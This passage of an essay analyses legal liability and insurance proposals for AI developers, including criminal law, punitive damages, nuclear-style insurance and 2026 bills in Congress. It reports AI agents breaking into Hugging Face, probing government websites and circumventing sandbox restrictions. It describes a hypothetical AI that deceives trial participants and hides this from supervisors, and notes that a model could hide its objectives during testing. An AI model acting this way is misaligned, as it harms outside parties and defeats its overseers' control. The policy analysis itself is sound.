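The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to someone who intentionally enters a computer without permission, and a company can be guilty through its employees. If an employee had broken into Hugging Face on OpenAI's behalf, prosecutors would have had a familiar case. But the law does not treat software as an employee or as a person that can form an intention, so prosecutors would have to show that someone at OpenAI meant the system to break in, or at least knew that it was doing so.

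The engineers could probably answer that they had told the system to complete a test inside a closed environment. Carelessness in closing that environment is different from intending to enter someone else's computer. Bloomberg Law quotes Anthropic's warning that agents may follow instructions in ways "contrary to the user's actual intent".

This defence weakens as a developer runs more tests. If one test run in 50,000 ends in a break-in, a developer that knows this and runs a million tests should expect about 20 break-ins. Criminal law often treats someone who is practically certain of a result as knowing that it will happen, but courts don't usually apply this rule when the certainty is only statistical. Carmakers, for example, know that some of their cars will kill people, but prosecutors don't charge them with knowingly killing.

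Prosecutors might also argue that managers deliberately avoided finding out what their AI agents were doing. They would need evidence that the managers suspected the truth and took steps not to learn it. A company's ordinary failure to read thousands of logs would not be enough. The logs could help prosecutors, because AI agents leave a much fuller record of their actions than a bond trader or a drilling crew does. But this also gives a company worried about prosecution a reason to keep fewer records or search them less. Arlen and Kraakman identified the same problem with heavy fines.

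Some offences do not require intent. PG&E and BP pleaded guilty to manslaughter although neither had meant to kill anyone. If an AI system's actions killed people, prosecutors could try similar charges. They would have to prove that the company had been extremely careless, in an industry with few settled standards of care. Victims in a civil case would have to prove only ordinary carelessness, and in some cases would not have to prove fault.

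Anthropic's prospectus could help the victims. It told investors that the company's models had been caught "circumventing network and sandbox restrictions" (a sandbox is a closed environment for running software safely), so Anthropic could hardly claim later that nobody foresaw a break-in. Companies give such warnings because investors can sue them for hiding risks. Securities law therefore encourages developers to write down what could go wrong, whereas a criminal law that punished only executives who knew about a danger, like Britain's law on causing a bank to fail, might discourage them from doing so.

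### Why did they slow down?

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models and would wait 14 days before using newly trained AI to research future models. OpenAI had dropped plans to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September because its researchers had safety concerns. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI had also paused training of its latest models after its agents probed American government websites.

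These pauses are not clear evidence of deterrence. OpenAI paused after incidents that could have led to lawsuits or charges, but a company alarmed only at losing control of its agents would have paused at the same time. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to fix the problem first, because an agent that exceeds its authority is a bad product.

Anthropic denies that an incident caused its delay. Amodei says the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A company that feared lawsuits might have denied an incident too, since admitting one would help the people suing it. But lawyers worried about lawsuits would probably not have wanted Amodei to publish a 4,000-word essay about the dangers of the company's products. In the essay, he also calls for mandatory testing and limits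 on the whole industry. Such rules would reduce the disadvantage of being careful alone and would also burden his competitors.

The delay could be expensive. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% between the second and third quarters. If all that growth depended on new models, and a six-week delay pushed it back by six weeks, the delay would reduce quarterly revenue by about 16%, or by $2.8 billion in a quarter like the last one. The true cost is probably smaller, because existing models also attract customers, and the company may save some money by renting less computing power at short notice.

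Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. *Anthropic Aktie* lists other good news from the same day, including the company's entry into major MSCI share indexes and an analyst's forecast of strong growth, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay. But it does cast some doubt on the idea that slowing down always lowers a developer's share price.

Concern about safety, worried staff and the risk of losing customers seem more likely to be the main reasons for the pauses than fear of legal penalties. The fines set by law are small, and none of the developers appears to have faced charges over the break-ins. For Anthropic, the value of its shares may matter too. On the day the shares listed, Amodei promised that the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure", as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after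 record IPO* reports. He has also said that Anthropic will extend the delay if its safety work is not good enough by January. That promise would be much harder to keep if a rival were releasing a stronger model at the time.

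## Proposals for making AI developers bear the risk

Fines on AI developers are small, insurers offer them little cover, and none of them could pay for a disaster costing many times its assets. Several legal scholars and economists have proposed ways to make developers bear more of the risk, mostly borrowing from nuclear power, banking and insurance. Some would make developers pay for the risk before a disaster happens, while others would give someone else, such as a rival or a rich founder, a reason to prevent it.

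### Damages for a near miss

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) proposes making developers pay for catastrophes that nearly happened. If an AI system caused modest harm that could easily have been far worse, a court would order the developer to compensate the victims and to pay punitive damages (money on top of compensation) for the larger risk. The developer would then pay for that risk while it still had money, which it might not after a catastrophe.

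In his example, an AI system is running a trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug does $100,000 of harm to each of 100 participants, or $10 million in all. A court finds that deploying the system also created a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so each participant would receive another $20 million.

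Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for each victim's share:

*S* = *N* × (*c* / *C*) × (*e* / *E*)

Here *N* is the expected catastrophic harm ($2 billion), *c* is the victim's own compensation, and *C* is all the payable harm the developer could have expected to cause. The last fraction adjusts for how closely the victim's injury relates to the catastrophic risk. *e* is 1 if precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they cut that risk by only 10%. *E* is the average *e* across all the injuries. A participant hurt by a mislabelled bottle would get little, because better labels don't stop an AI system from deceiving people.

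The size of the award depends heavily on *C*. If only one such deployment in ten would lead to injuries and a lawsuit, the expected payable harm is $1 million rather than $10 million, and the total award rises to $20 billion. This is Becker's rule of dividing the harm by the chance of having to pay for it. Weil defines *C* as expected harm but suggests measuring it by the harm the system actually did, which would make the award ten times too small in this case. If only one deployment in a hundred led to a lawsuit, the right award would be $200 billion, and many developers would be judgment-proof again.

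The proposal therefore depends on small failures being fairly common, and Weil accepts that it works badly where they aren't. The break-ins of 2026 suggest that some dangerous behaviour shows up early. In principle, Hugging Face could have sued OpenAI for the cost of the intrusion plus a share of any larger risk the court found.

American law is a serious obstacle to large punitive damages. Courts usually require malice or recklessness, though Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could drop the malice requirement. The Constitution also limits the size of awards, and states can't change that. In 2003 the Supreme Court wrote that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and the award in the drug trial is 200 times the compensation. But in 1993 the Court upheld an award 526 times the actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much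 more harm.

Courts would also have to quantify the risk of a catastrophe that never happened. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, expects their estimates to vary so much that developers might gain more from spending on lawyers than on safety. Weil replies that any policy on AI risk depends on such an estimate, and that a jury has the advantage of having seen how the system failed. That advantage is limited because he also wants jurors to judge the risk by what the developer knew, or should have known, when it deployed the system.

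No industry has used punitive damages in this way. American aviation regulators do roughly the opposite with near misses, usually waiving the penalty for a pilot who promptly reports an accidental mistake. Huge awards might lead AI developers to hide their near misses, much as heavy fines can discourage companies from policing themselves. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, suggest that legislatures could require companies to investigate their own risks.

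### The nuclear bargain

The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power in the 1950s. Electricity companies wouldn't build plants if one accident could ruin them, and private insurers wouldn't cover the worst case. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to buy insurance and, in return, capped their liability.

US nuclear accident cover now has two layers. Each reactor site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, operators across the country pay up to about $166 million for each large reactor they run, in yearly instalments of about $25 million. With roughly 95 reactors, the two layers come to about $16 billion. The operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress decides whether to help the remaining victims. After a serious accident, the operator gives up most of its legal defences, so victims don't have to prove carelessness.

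The insurers paid about $70 million over the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, well within the first layer. The system has never had to cover anything like the 2011 Fukushima accident, which Japan's government expected to cost more than 20 trillion yen, roughly ten times the American pool.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes making AI developers strictly liable for any event that caused, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. The liability would be exclusive, so victims couldn't sue a developer's suppliers or customers. It would also be capped, and the developer would have to insure the full capped amount.

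Compulsory insurance is meant to deal with overconfidence as well as with companies' inability to pay for the damage they cause. The companies keenest to build a dangerous system are likely to be those that most underestimate the danger (economists call this the winner's curse). Such a company has to account for a premium due this year, even though it may ignore a disaster it doesn't expect.

Insurance makes a company more careful only if the insurer can tell how careful it is, as Shavell showed. Nuclear insurers try to find out by sending engineers to inspect plants, and they give the owners recommendations. Because the insurers pool their money in one body, an owner can't switch to a laxer competitor. Plant owners also inspect one another's plants through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which they set up after the Three Mile Island accident. When one company ignored the institute's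 warnings, Trout writes, the institute took them to the company's board and the federal regulator, and two of the company's top executives lost their jobs.

American nuclear plants have been much safer since Three Mile Island, but the government also tightened its rules, so it is hard to say how much the insurers contributed. Cyber insurance is a less encouraging comparison. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) drew on it in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* and concluded that liability and insurance can do only so much to make AI safer.

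In a later article on regulation by insurance, Trout accepts that a badly designed insurance requirement would do little. He would limit it to a few major developers and to the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. A single specialised insurer, ideally owned jointly by the developers, would provide the cover. A developer couldn't use an insurer that it alone owned, since that would only move money within the same company. A single insurer could pay for safety research or lobby for stricter rules without competing insurers benefiting for free.

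The design copies what seems to have worked for nuclear power, but regulators know how to make a reactor safe, and nobody knows how to do the same for an arbitrarily capable AI system. Weil rejects the nuclear model partly for this reason. While that gap remains, he thinks developers or their insurers should bear the worst losses instead of leaving them to the public.

Trout replies that bankruptcy already limits liability, so a cap well above what developers could pay would be an improvement. He also suggests that a cap much above $200 billion would only make developers do less business, without making them more careful. The earlier example of the $100 billion company suggests otherwise. With $200 billion of cover at a fair price, the safeguard would save the company $1 billion a year in premiums and perhaps another $0.5 billion in expected losses to its shareholders, so the company would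 still refuse to spend $2 billion on it. The safeguard would break even only with about $300 billion of cover. A $200 billion cap also no longer looks high. Anthropic was worth eight times that in December 2026, so the cap could protect its shareholders from losses they would otherwise suffer.

### Making rivals pay

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that if a developer causes a catastrophe and runs out of money, the other frontier developers should have to cover the remaining damage in proportion to their own riskiness. Victims would collect more, and each developer would have a reason to watch the others.

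Suppose there are five developers like the $100 billion company, each with a 1% yearly chance of causing a $1,000 billion disaster. Any one disaster would now ruin all five. If all of them bought the $2 billion safeguard, each would cut its expected yearly losses by $0.5 billion from its own risk and $2 billion from the other four's, which is more than it spent. But a developer that skipped the safeguard while the others bought it would save $2 billion and add only $0.5 billion to its expected losses.

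Shared liability therefore gives the five developers a reason to agree on safeguards and check that everybody keeps to them, but it doesn't make any developer more careful on its own. They would have to show their rivals some of their most valuable secrets. Friedman suggests exempting such agreements from antitrust law to remove any doubt that they are legal. Senator Josh Hawley has already rejected the idea of an antitrust exemption for AI companies, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*.

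The best precedent is again nuclear power, where every reactor owner owes money for an accident at any plant and the owners police one another. But the Price-Anderson Act limits each owner's contribution, so one accident can't bankrupt the whole industry.

Friedman models his proposal on the guaranty funds of American states, which make insurance companies pay the claims of an insurer that fails. But *Guaranty Funds and Risk-Taking* (Lee, Mayers and Smith, 1997) found that insurers owned by shareholders held riskier investments after their states introduced a fund. Moral hazard seems to have outweighed any extra monitoring by competitors.

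Friedman would limit moral hazard by making the developer responsible spend everything it has before the others pay, though he would allow exceptions, such as when the developer was close to a breakthrough in safety. He adds that any remaining moral hazard would at least give rivals more reason to keep watch, whereas today the public bears the cost. That is a fair point about who pays, but insurance companies had the same reason to watch one another.

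The formula for sharing the bill is another weakness. Friedman suggests estimating riskiness from factors such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. These mostly measure how big a developer is, so a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one of the same size.

### The government as insurer

Governments often end up paying for disasters whether or not they promised to. In the second of his 2024 papers, Trout argues that they should therefore charge for the risk in advance. Every developer training a model above a certain size would pay a fee for each training run, based on the harm it might do. Like full insurance in the earlier example, this would make the $100 billion company buy the safeguard. Because the fee is due before anything goes wrong, the developer doesn't need enough money to pay for the disaster.

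A government office is unlikely to know the right fee, so Trout would survey experts, including the developers, and reward them for informative answers. Under this method, called the Bayesian Truth Serum, experts give their own view and predict what others will say, and they earn more for answers that prove more common than the group predicted. Suppose 30% of experts put the risk of a disaster above 1%, but the group's average prediction was that 15% would. That answer is twice as common as predicted, so the experts who gave it earn a bonus. Developers would still want to understate their own risk, but the government could ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee.

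The fees would help pay for safety research, which developers tend to underfund because their rivals can use the results. The government would add the most money to projects that several developers supported. Under the formula he recommends, a project that received $1 million from each of four developers would end up with $16 million in total, while one that received $4 million from a single developer would get no extra money.

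Governments have not been good at pricing the risks they cover. The American nuclear programme once charged plants for government cover at a fixed rate per unit of power output, which, as Trout points out, gave operators no reason to run a plant more carefully. Germany's savings banks lent to riskier borrowers while they had a free state guarantee. Federal flood insurance charged many American homeowners too little for decades, and the programme had to borrow more than $20 billion from the Treasury.

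Trout's plan might repeat the nuclear mistake, because he recommends basing the fee on how much computing a developer uses in training. A developer could then lower its fee by training a smaller model, but buying the safeguard would lower it only if the experts also judged each developer's precautions.

Expert opinion may also be too divided to support a price. Friedman cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts in which the median estimate of the chance that AI causes an extinction-level event was 5%, but a tenth of respondents put it at 25% or more. The best reply is Weil's point about juries, that every other policy also relies on a guess. Setting the fee at zero is probably a worse guess than basing it on divided expert estimates.

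### Taking the founder's fortune

Lynn LoPucki, a bankruptcy scholar, warned in *The Death of Liability* (1996) that companies could arrange their assets so that people who won lawsuits against them would collect nothing. The law professor Nina Mendelson proposed a remedy in *A Control-Based Approach to Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (2002). If a company couldn't pay for damage it caused, victims could seek the rest from a shareholder who controlled it. Small investors would keep their limited liability, so the shares would still be easy to trade.

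Suppose a founder controls the $100 billion company but owns only 5% of it, worth $5 billion. The safeguard costs her $100 million a year and saves her an expected $25 million. If she also has $15 billion elsewhere that victims could take, the saving rises to $100 million and she breaks even. A founder who owned half the company would need $150 billion elsewhere to break even. The rule would therefore work best on people who control a company, own little of it and have a fortune outside it. Many founders have most of their money in the company, where a disaster would destroy it before any victim could claim it.

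The closest evidence comes from pollution and banking, and it is fairly good. American parent companies spent less on preventing pollution after the Supreme Court shielded them from their subsidiaries' cleanup bills, and banks whose shareholders had double liability got into trouble less often. Making shareholders, including parent companies, liable for harm from AI could stop a rich company from putting its riskiest model into a subsidiary with no money.

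The strongest objection is that companies can easily rearrange who controls them. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company elects most of Anthropic's directors, and a nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI. A rule aimed at rich founders might encourage more of them to hand control to bodies with little to lose. Courts could look instead at who made the decisions, as some American courts did with parent companies before 1998, and hold that person liable even after a sale. But judges disagreed about how to apply that test even to ordinary parent companies.

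### Prison for executives

A founder with no money left can still go to prison. The economist Dean Baker and several senators want executives to face criminal charges when their AI systems cause serious harm. The most specific plan is the AI Agent Accountability Act, which Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced in October 2026. Murphy says it would force the heads of large AI companies to "develop responsibly or face prison time".

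According to MeriTalk, the bill would apply the main American hacking law to anyone who knowingly runs an AI agent that recklessly causes damage by hacking. A developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew or had reason to know that its agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions. Prosecutors would no longer have to show that someone at the company meant the agent to break in, which would close much of the gap that the 2026 break-ins exposed.

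The phrase "reason to know" also makes the bill tougher than Britain's law on causing a bank to fail, which applies only to managers who were aware of the danger. Under the bill, executives who avoid asking awkward questions could still be liable. After four developers reported break-ins in a single summer, none could easily claim to have had no reason to suspect its agents.

American food and drug law already allows something similar. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of a supermarket chain, over rats in a warehouse, although he had delegated the cleaning. He was fined $250. Prosecutors have had some success in dangerous industries too. Don Blankenship, who ran Massey Energy before the 2010 explosion, got a year in prison for conspiring to break mine safety rules. Neither case shows whether other executives became more careful, and the studies in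 the Campbell review found that punishing individuals had almost no effect on average.

The threat of prison won't worry executives who, like many bankers before 2008, don't expect a disaster. Supporters could reply that the bill punishes executives for missing precautions, which they can check for today, rather than for failing to predict a disaster. That reply is convincing only if the required precautions are clear. If courts decide afterwards what was "reasonable", the threat may drive careful managers out of the industry while confident ones stay.

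### Should rules come first?

Van der Merwe and colleagues think liability should support regulation rather than replace it, and would choose regulation if they had to pick one. They share the worry about companies that can't pay, but most of their other objections to relying on liability would apply even to a developer with unlimited money. Someone whose bank password is stolen may never learn that an AI system was involved. Harm spread thinly over millions of people, such as damage to an election, rarely leads to a successful lawsuit. Cases can take years, and most end in settlements, which set no precedent.

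They also think liability could encourage the wrong companies, because the developers least worried about lawsuits would move fastest. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, put this argument into a mathematical model. In a simplified version, each copy of an AI product is worth *u* to its user and does an expected harm *e* to each of *N* people and to the developer. Society should allow the product only if

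*u* ≥ (*N* + 1) × *e*

Without regulation, the developer counts only the harm to itself, so it releases the product whenever *u* is at least *e*. Making it pay for the harm to everyone else adds *N* × *e* to its costs, so its decision matches society's.

This works only if the developer and society agree about *e*. If the developer thinks the harm is a tenth of what society expects, it will release products whose expected harm, by society's estimate, is up to ten times their value. A developer that expects no harm will release anything, even if its liability is unlimited. Some mortgage traders bought houses near the top of the market, which suggests that such optimism is a realistic worry.

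A tax set in advance could correct the developer's decision about full release, but the government couldn't tailor it to each developer's private beliefs, so developers would test too much or too little. Guerreiro and colleagues find that a regulator can do better by deciding in two stages. It first approves the product or orders a trial on a limited number of users, and after a trial it allows full release or withdraws the product. They compare this to the "regulatory sandboxes" in which more than 50 financial regulators let companies try new products on small groups of customers.

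An earlier version of the paper, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023), found instead that regulatory approval alone was not enough, and that compulsory testing combined with liability came close to the best result when tests were cheap, even if liability was limited. Two assumptions seem to explain the change. The 2023 version assumed that everyone had the same beliefs about the risk, so liability worked better. It also let the developer choose how novel the system would be, and therefore how risky, and a regulator who only approved finished products couldn't correct that choice. In the 2025 version, the developer has already built the system.

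Real developers choose what to build and are probably too optimistic about it, so the two versions together support using both tests and liability. Neither helps much if the danger doesn't show up in a trial. A model that hid its objectives during testing, as Anthropic warns its own models might, could pass the trial and cause harm afterwards. Both versions also assume that withdrawing a product ends the harm.

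The usual reply is that regulators know less than developers. Weil argues that agencies are badly placed to understand the most advanced systems, so some of their rules will be too strict and others too lax. Friedman adds that rules go out of date. For example, a safety audit required only for models above a certain size would miss a smaller model that had become just as dangerous. Weil's better argument is that regulators can enforce only precautions that already exist. Nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliable, and a developer that will have to pay for any harm has a reason to find out. A negligence rule gives developers much less reason to do so, because they can meet the standard with existing methods.

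But knowing more about a system doesn't make a developer a better judge of whether to release it. The banks knew far more about their mortgage bonds than their regulators did. A regulator can also require developers to hand over test results, and it can see that a model broke out of its test environment without understanding the model as well as its builders do.

In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) concedes that liability won't produce enough safety research, since rivals can copy the results. It also can't penalise a developer for publishing model details that help slower rivals catch up, even if the leaders then cut corners to stay ahead. Developers may also move to countries with weaker laws, and governments that use AI themselves are often immune from lawsuits and care more about votes than damages. Weil would still put liability at the centre, but he wants legislatures to announce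 the rules in advance and to require insurance before a dangerous system is deployed. A developer that couldn't get affordable cover, or raise enough money to insure itself, would not be allowed to deploy the system, which makes the requirement close to a licence granted by insurers.

### Bills in Congress

American lawmakers proposed several changes to AI liability in 2026. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) reports that she released it as a draft on October 7. The same day, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a plan for dealing with "catastrophic" AI risks.

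Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) describes a much longer draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn. Hendrix's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) covers a draft that Trahan wrote with Representative Jay Obernolte.

| Bill | Stage | What it would do to liability |
|---|---|---|
| Trump America AI Act (Blackburn) | Discussion draft, March 2026 | Allow negligence and strict liability claims against developers |
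| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Block state laws aimed specifically at AI development for three years; keep general state laws |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley and Murphy) | Announced October 2026 | Make developers and operators liable, criminally and in civil court, for hacking by AI agents |
| CLAIM Act (Trahan) | Draft, October 2026 | Make it easier for third parties to sue developers |

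Blackburn's draft has two provisions that matter for large harms. If a developer and a company using its model both contributed to the damage, victims could collect the whole amount from either, so they could still be compensated if one were a small company with no money. The second provision concerns what victims have to prove. They usually have to show that a safer design was possible, which is difficult if nobody knows how to build one. The draft would drop that requirement for "manifestly unreasonable" designs.

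The Obernolte and Trahan draft would probably leave ordinary negligence claims in place, because these rest on general state law. It would also set federal safety duties for frontier developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million.

Anthropic has drafted its own federal bill. Amodei wants mandatory testing and industry-wide limits, which would constrain companies before harm occurs rather than make them pay more afterwards. Hawley said at the September hearing that AI companies should not write the regulations. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes support from both parties for civil and criminal liability, but President Trump has repeatedly rejected new rules for AI.

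Making it easier to sue raises the chance that a developer pays, but not the amount it can pay. If victims' chance of winning against the $100 billion company rose from half to certainty, the safeguard's value to its shareholders would rise from $0.25 billion to $0.5 billion a year, and they would still refuse to spend $2 billion on it. Easier lawsuits would do more to deter smaller harms, which a developer can afford to compensate. Weil's punitive damages would also start with those harms.

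### When nobody is left to sue

An AI catastrophe might destroy the legal system or kill everyone. No one could then sue or prosecute the developer, so shared liability, the risk of losing the founder's fortune and the threat of prison would deter it only from risking smaller disasters.

An apparent advantage of compulsory insurance is that the developer pays the premium in advance, but a commercial insurer would leave the risk of human extinction out of that premium. Insurers charge for the claims they expect to pay, and they would never pay a claim for extinction. They would therefore reward only precautions that also prevented survivable accidents.

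Some proposals could still work. A regulator can block a release, and the Hawley and Murphy bill would let federal and state attorneys general ask a court to stop an agent that was attempting to hack. Punitive damages could work if a near miss led to a lawsuit that finished before any catastrophe, but such lawsuits often take years. A government fee could account for the risk of extinction because it would depend on expected harm rather than on anyone's future claims.

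A fee or damages award that covered the full risk could be too large to pay. Weil gives the example of a system with a one-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction. If each of eight billion lives is worth $10 million, roughly the value that American agencies use, that risk alone would cost the developer $80 billion, more than a year of Anthropic's revenue at its recent rate. At one in a thousand, it would cost $80 trillion. No developer could pay that, so for anyone who thinks the risk is at least that high, charging the full price would amount to banning the system.
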